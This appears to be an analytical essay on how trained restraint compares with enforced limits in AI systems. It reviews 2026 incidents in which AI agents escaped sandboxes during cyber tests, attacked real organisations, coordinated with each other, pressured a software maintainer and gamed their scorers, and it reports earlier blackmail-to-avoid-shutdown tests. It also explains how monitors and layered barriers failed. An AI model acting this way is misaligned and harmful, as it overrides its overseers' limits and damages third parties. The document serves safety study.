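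### Hard constraints that exist only in training

Anthropic trains Claude to follow the hard constraints in its constitution, such as the ban on helping with biological weapons. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the principles during training to criticise and revise its own responses. Azar (2026) writes in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic also uses the document to produce synthetic training data and rank responses.

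After training, a hard constraint exists only in the same network parameters that produce the rest of Claude's behaviour. An auditor can work out which requests an access rule rejects by reading it, but can find out how reliably a model follows a hard constraint only by experiment, and the results cover only the incentives to break it that were tested.

Anthropic also releases its models with separate classifiers that block some dangerous requests and actions. Such a classifier is an enforced limit as long as the model can't influence its output, which depends partly on whether the classifier's input includes the model's own account of what it is doing.

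### How far trained restraint carries over

In earlier research by Anthropic, AI models from several developers sometimes chose to do harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop Claude from doing this. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that the model chose blackmail in 22% of trials before the training, 15% after training on examples of good responses, and 3% after training on the same responses with ethical reasoning added.

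A second comparison examined how closely training data must resemble the test. In one dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. About 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that imitated the test. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on close imitations improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The model trained on giving advice seems to have learned something broader than a list of forbidden acts, and trained restraint needs that breadth to cover unforeseen cases.

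These experiments used older Claude models and fictional situations, so they can't show what a model does when it believes the stakes are real. In *Teaching Claude why*, skybrian quotes Anthropic as saying that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, in which Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of cases. But Haiku 4.5 often remarked that such scenarios looked like tests. Willison quotes Anthropic as concluding that it didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real extreme situations.

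How far a restraint extends also depends on the documents a model was trained on earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage before the usual alignment training, in which models were trained on documents discussing the rules they were to follow. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which rules the documents had discussed, so a developer who examined only the final stage of training would see no difference between them.

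Success on the blackmail test doesn't rule out other misbehaviour. Since models improved on that test, Anthropic has published case studies in which models altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. The case studies don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

### Low failure rates and suspicious models

A low failure rate is hard to interpret if the model suspects it is being tested, as Haiku 4.5 often did. If a model recognised 90% of its test scenarios and behaved well in all of those, it could break the rules in 30% of the rest and still have an overall failure rate of 3%.

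Rates in tests can also differ greatly from rates found by monitoring. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's documentation for the Claude model Mythos Preview, the model acted destructively in 18% to 25% of coding tests in which evaluators had written part of its output in advance, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses, though this figure covers a different kind of misbehaviour and only the cases the monitors noticed. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a task of 1,000 responses would have a 9.5% chance of including at least one such case.

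### A limit that was missing

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but configuration mistakes had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs of four models, with the models' usual security classifiers switched off.

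In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it then got into a real security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

With no working barrier, safety depended on the models' restraint, which depended on what they believed. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Researchers edited the evidence and reran the model from various points in the incident. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

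Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. In reruns with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns.

A trained rule against attacking strangers takes effect only when the model concludes that it is dealing with strangers, whereas an access rule applies whatever the model believes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. The company lists this "biased reasoning" separately from recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when it could cause harm.

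The bias also affected a monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning after the event and looks for reckless behaviour. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Other safeguards did better. The classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and the classifier in its coding product would have blocked two. Because these tests used known incidents, they give little evidence of how the safeguards would handle new ones.

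Anthropic then built an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Suspecting a simulation may therefore make a model behave better in an ethics test and worse in a hacking exercise, so testers can't correct for this suspicion by assuming it always has the same effect.

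A missing limit can also matter in everyday use. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a test by the security firm Aikido in which an agent running Opus 4.6 used a simulated gym's booking system. The gym restricted when customers could book, but the system didn't properly enforce the restriction, and the agent got round it in nine of ten runs. In two runs it also cancelled another simulated customer's reservation. Ten runs of one model are too few to give a precise rate, but a check in the booking system would have stopped the early bookings whichever model made them.

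### A limit that was too wide

AISI tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, to inform governments and developers. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' security classifiers. It did not tell the agents to leave outside people and systems alone, an instruction that had not seemed necessary in earlier tests for models with alignment training.

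In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said it was only narrowly avoided in several cases, because people's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented it. The activity began on 25 July 2026. General security monitoring detected it on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

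All seven models had the same freedom, so the differences between them must come from the models or from chance. The comparison is weak evidence about training in particular, because a less capable model may never get far enough to try. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

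Some prompts contained errors that led agents to believe the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make agents more likely to break rules, but some agents broke rules even when they had everything they needed.

The frequency of such behaviour varies widely with the situation. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found six harmful runs, or 0.004%. AISI's rate was 8%, about 2,000 times higher. Neither figure can serve as a general chance of a breach per run, partly because many of the agents in Anthropic's transcripts may have had no internet connection.

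### A limit that agents overcame

In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, by contrast, barriers were in place and agents got through them. The company was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which it didn't intend to release, could attack software. It ran each agent in a separate sandbox without direct internet access. OpenAI reports that agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a supporting service, reached the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

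The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset server workers, obtained some credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. It reported no effect on its own customers' data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and in about 700 cases joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. Agents had successfully falsified small passages in about 7% of the transcripts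 that METR evaluated.

Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and METR describes those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigation didn't cover the models' training or OpenAI's planned remedies, so the evidence on those comes from OpenAI alone.

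According to OpenAI, agents first gained unauthorised internet access in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and closed the known flaws over the next day. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had begun exploiting a different flaw. This is the search for the nearest open route that Yudkowsky described, except that these agents were breaking the barrier, not just finding a permitted way round it.

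Training had made the problem worse. In one training task, an agent obtained the hidden program it was meant to recreate, copied it and was rewarded. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of surrounding systems both increased over the training runs it examined. Langlois and Everitt had predicted something similar from tiny problems, in which methods that score whole attempts taught agents to get past a filter present during training.

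Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases from the company's other tests and its own use of Claude. Claude got round limits in its web tool, reached data that required a token or a fee, ran commands on a server without authorisation and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Not all of these cases involved overcoming a limit, since nothing stopped Claude from submitting the form. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for internal evaluations.

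### What would have prevented each failure

Enforcing the missing limit would have been the surest remedy. Anthropic believes that its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That only required checking that the connection was closed, whereas newer models still took harmful actions in about 30% of runs in the replication, even after retraining. But the people in charge thought the limit was already in place, and in that situation trained restraint is the only protection left. Anthropic therefore argues that Claude should behave well when other layers of protection fail.

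Tighter enforcement would also have helped most where the limit was too wide. AISI's agents needed the internet only to download tools, so a list of approved sites could have met that need while blocking messages to strangers. The institute is now building finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing. AISI had allowed open access to make its tests more realistic, and narrower access makes them less so.

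A plain instruction might also have helped. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its models' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the instructions and software that its customers get. Zhong and colleagues had much less success with strict wording on large coding tasks, so developers can't assume that instructions will work this well elsewhere.

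The limit that was overcome is the hardest case, because OpenAI had already tried enforcement. The company now plans several independent barriers, arguing that a group of agents would have to defeat all of them at once. That argument is weaker if agents share what they learn. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of both trying to get through a given barrier and succeeding. The table also shows the effect of making this 100 times less likely.

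| Barriers | Do agents share what they find? | Chance that some agent gets out | The same with agents 100 times less likely to break a barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Either | 86% | 2% |
| Two | No | 0.02% | 0.000002% |
| Two | Yes | 75% | 0.04% |

When agents share, one of them can break the first barrier and another the second, so the second barrier adds little unless attempts are rare, in which case it cuts the risk 50-fold. The calculation assumes the agents' chances are independent, but OpenAI found that messages from other agents had drawn models away from their assigned goals, so one agent's success may encourage others to try. A barrier that kept agents from communicating would therefore also protect the other barriers.

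Faster detection could also have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Staff would still have had to act on the alert, which they did not do in June. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that responds automatically. When it detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

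Both companies now treat the incidents as failures of training and of security. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considers what happened in July a failure of alignment as much as of security. The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI's remedies include rewarding aligned behaviour throughout reinforcement learning and setting thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run. It has not yet published results showing how much these changes reduce attempts.

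All three sets of incidents occurred in tests of hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. AISI and Anthropic both doubt that the incidents reflect ordinary use. A customer's agent is rarely told to attack anything, and it runs behind classifiers that would have blocked the work these tests required.

### Agents that don't simply maximise

Marklund and colleagues' theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and always finds the best policy for its proxy objective. The agents in these incidents fell well short of that. METR found that within hours of making contact, OpenAI's agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. They believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained these answers, so they didn't rely on them. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. Agents that understood their environment perfectly could have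 submitted the answers and stopped, so in this case the agents' ignorance led to more damage than perfect knowledge would have.

Some agents also ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this unless it expected something in return. Anthropic's internal research model abandoned an attack when it learned that its target was real. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic wrote that it didn't believe Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals, though it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks.

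The results on optimisation pressure fit better as a rough guide. OpenAI's benchmark has 898 tasks, of which 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from this group, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join these discussions. An agent that keeps searching after it runs out of legitimate options finds more illegitimate ones, whether or not it is maximising anything.

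A shield's guarantee applies unchanged to these agents because it doesn't depend on the agent's objective. Its conditions, a correct model and a check on every action, are harder to meet. Anthropic's exercises lacked the isolation their designers had assumed, and OpenAI's designers hadn't known that their agents could reach the internet through a supporting service.
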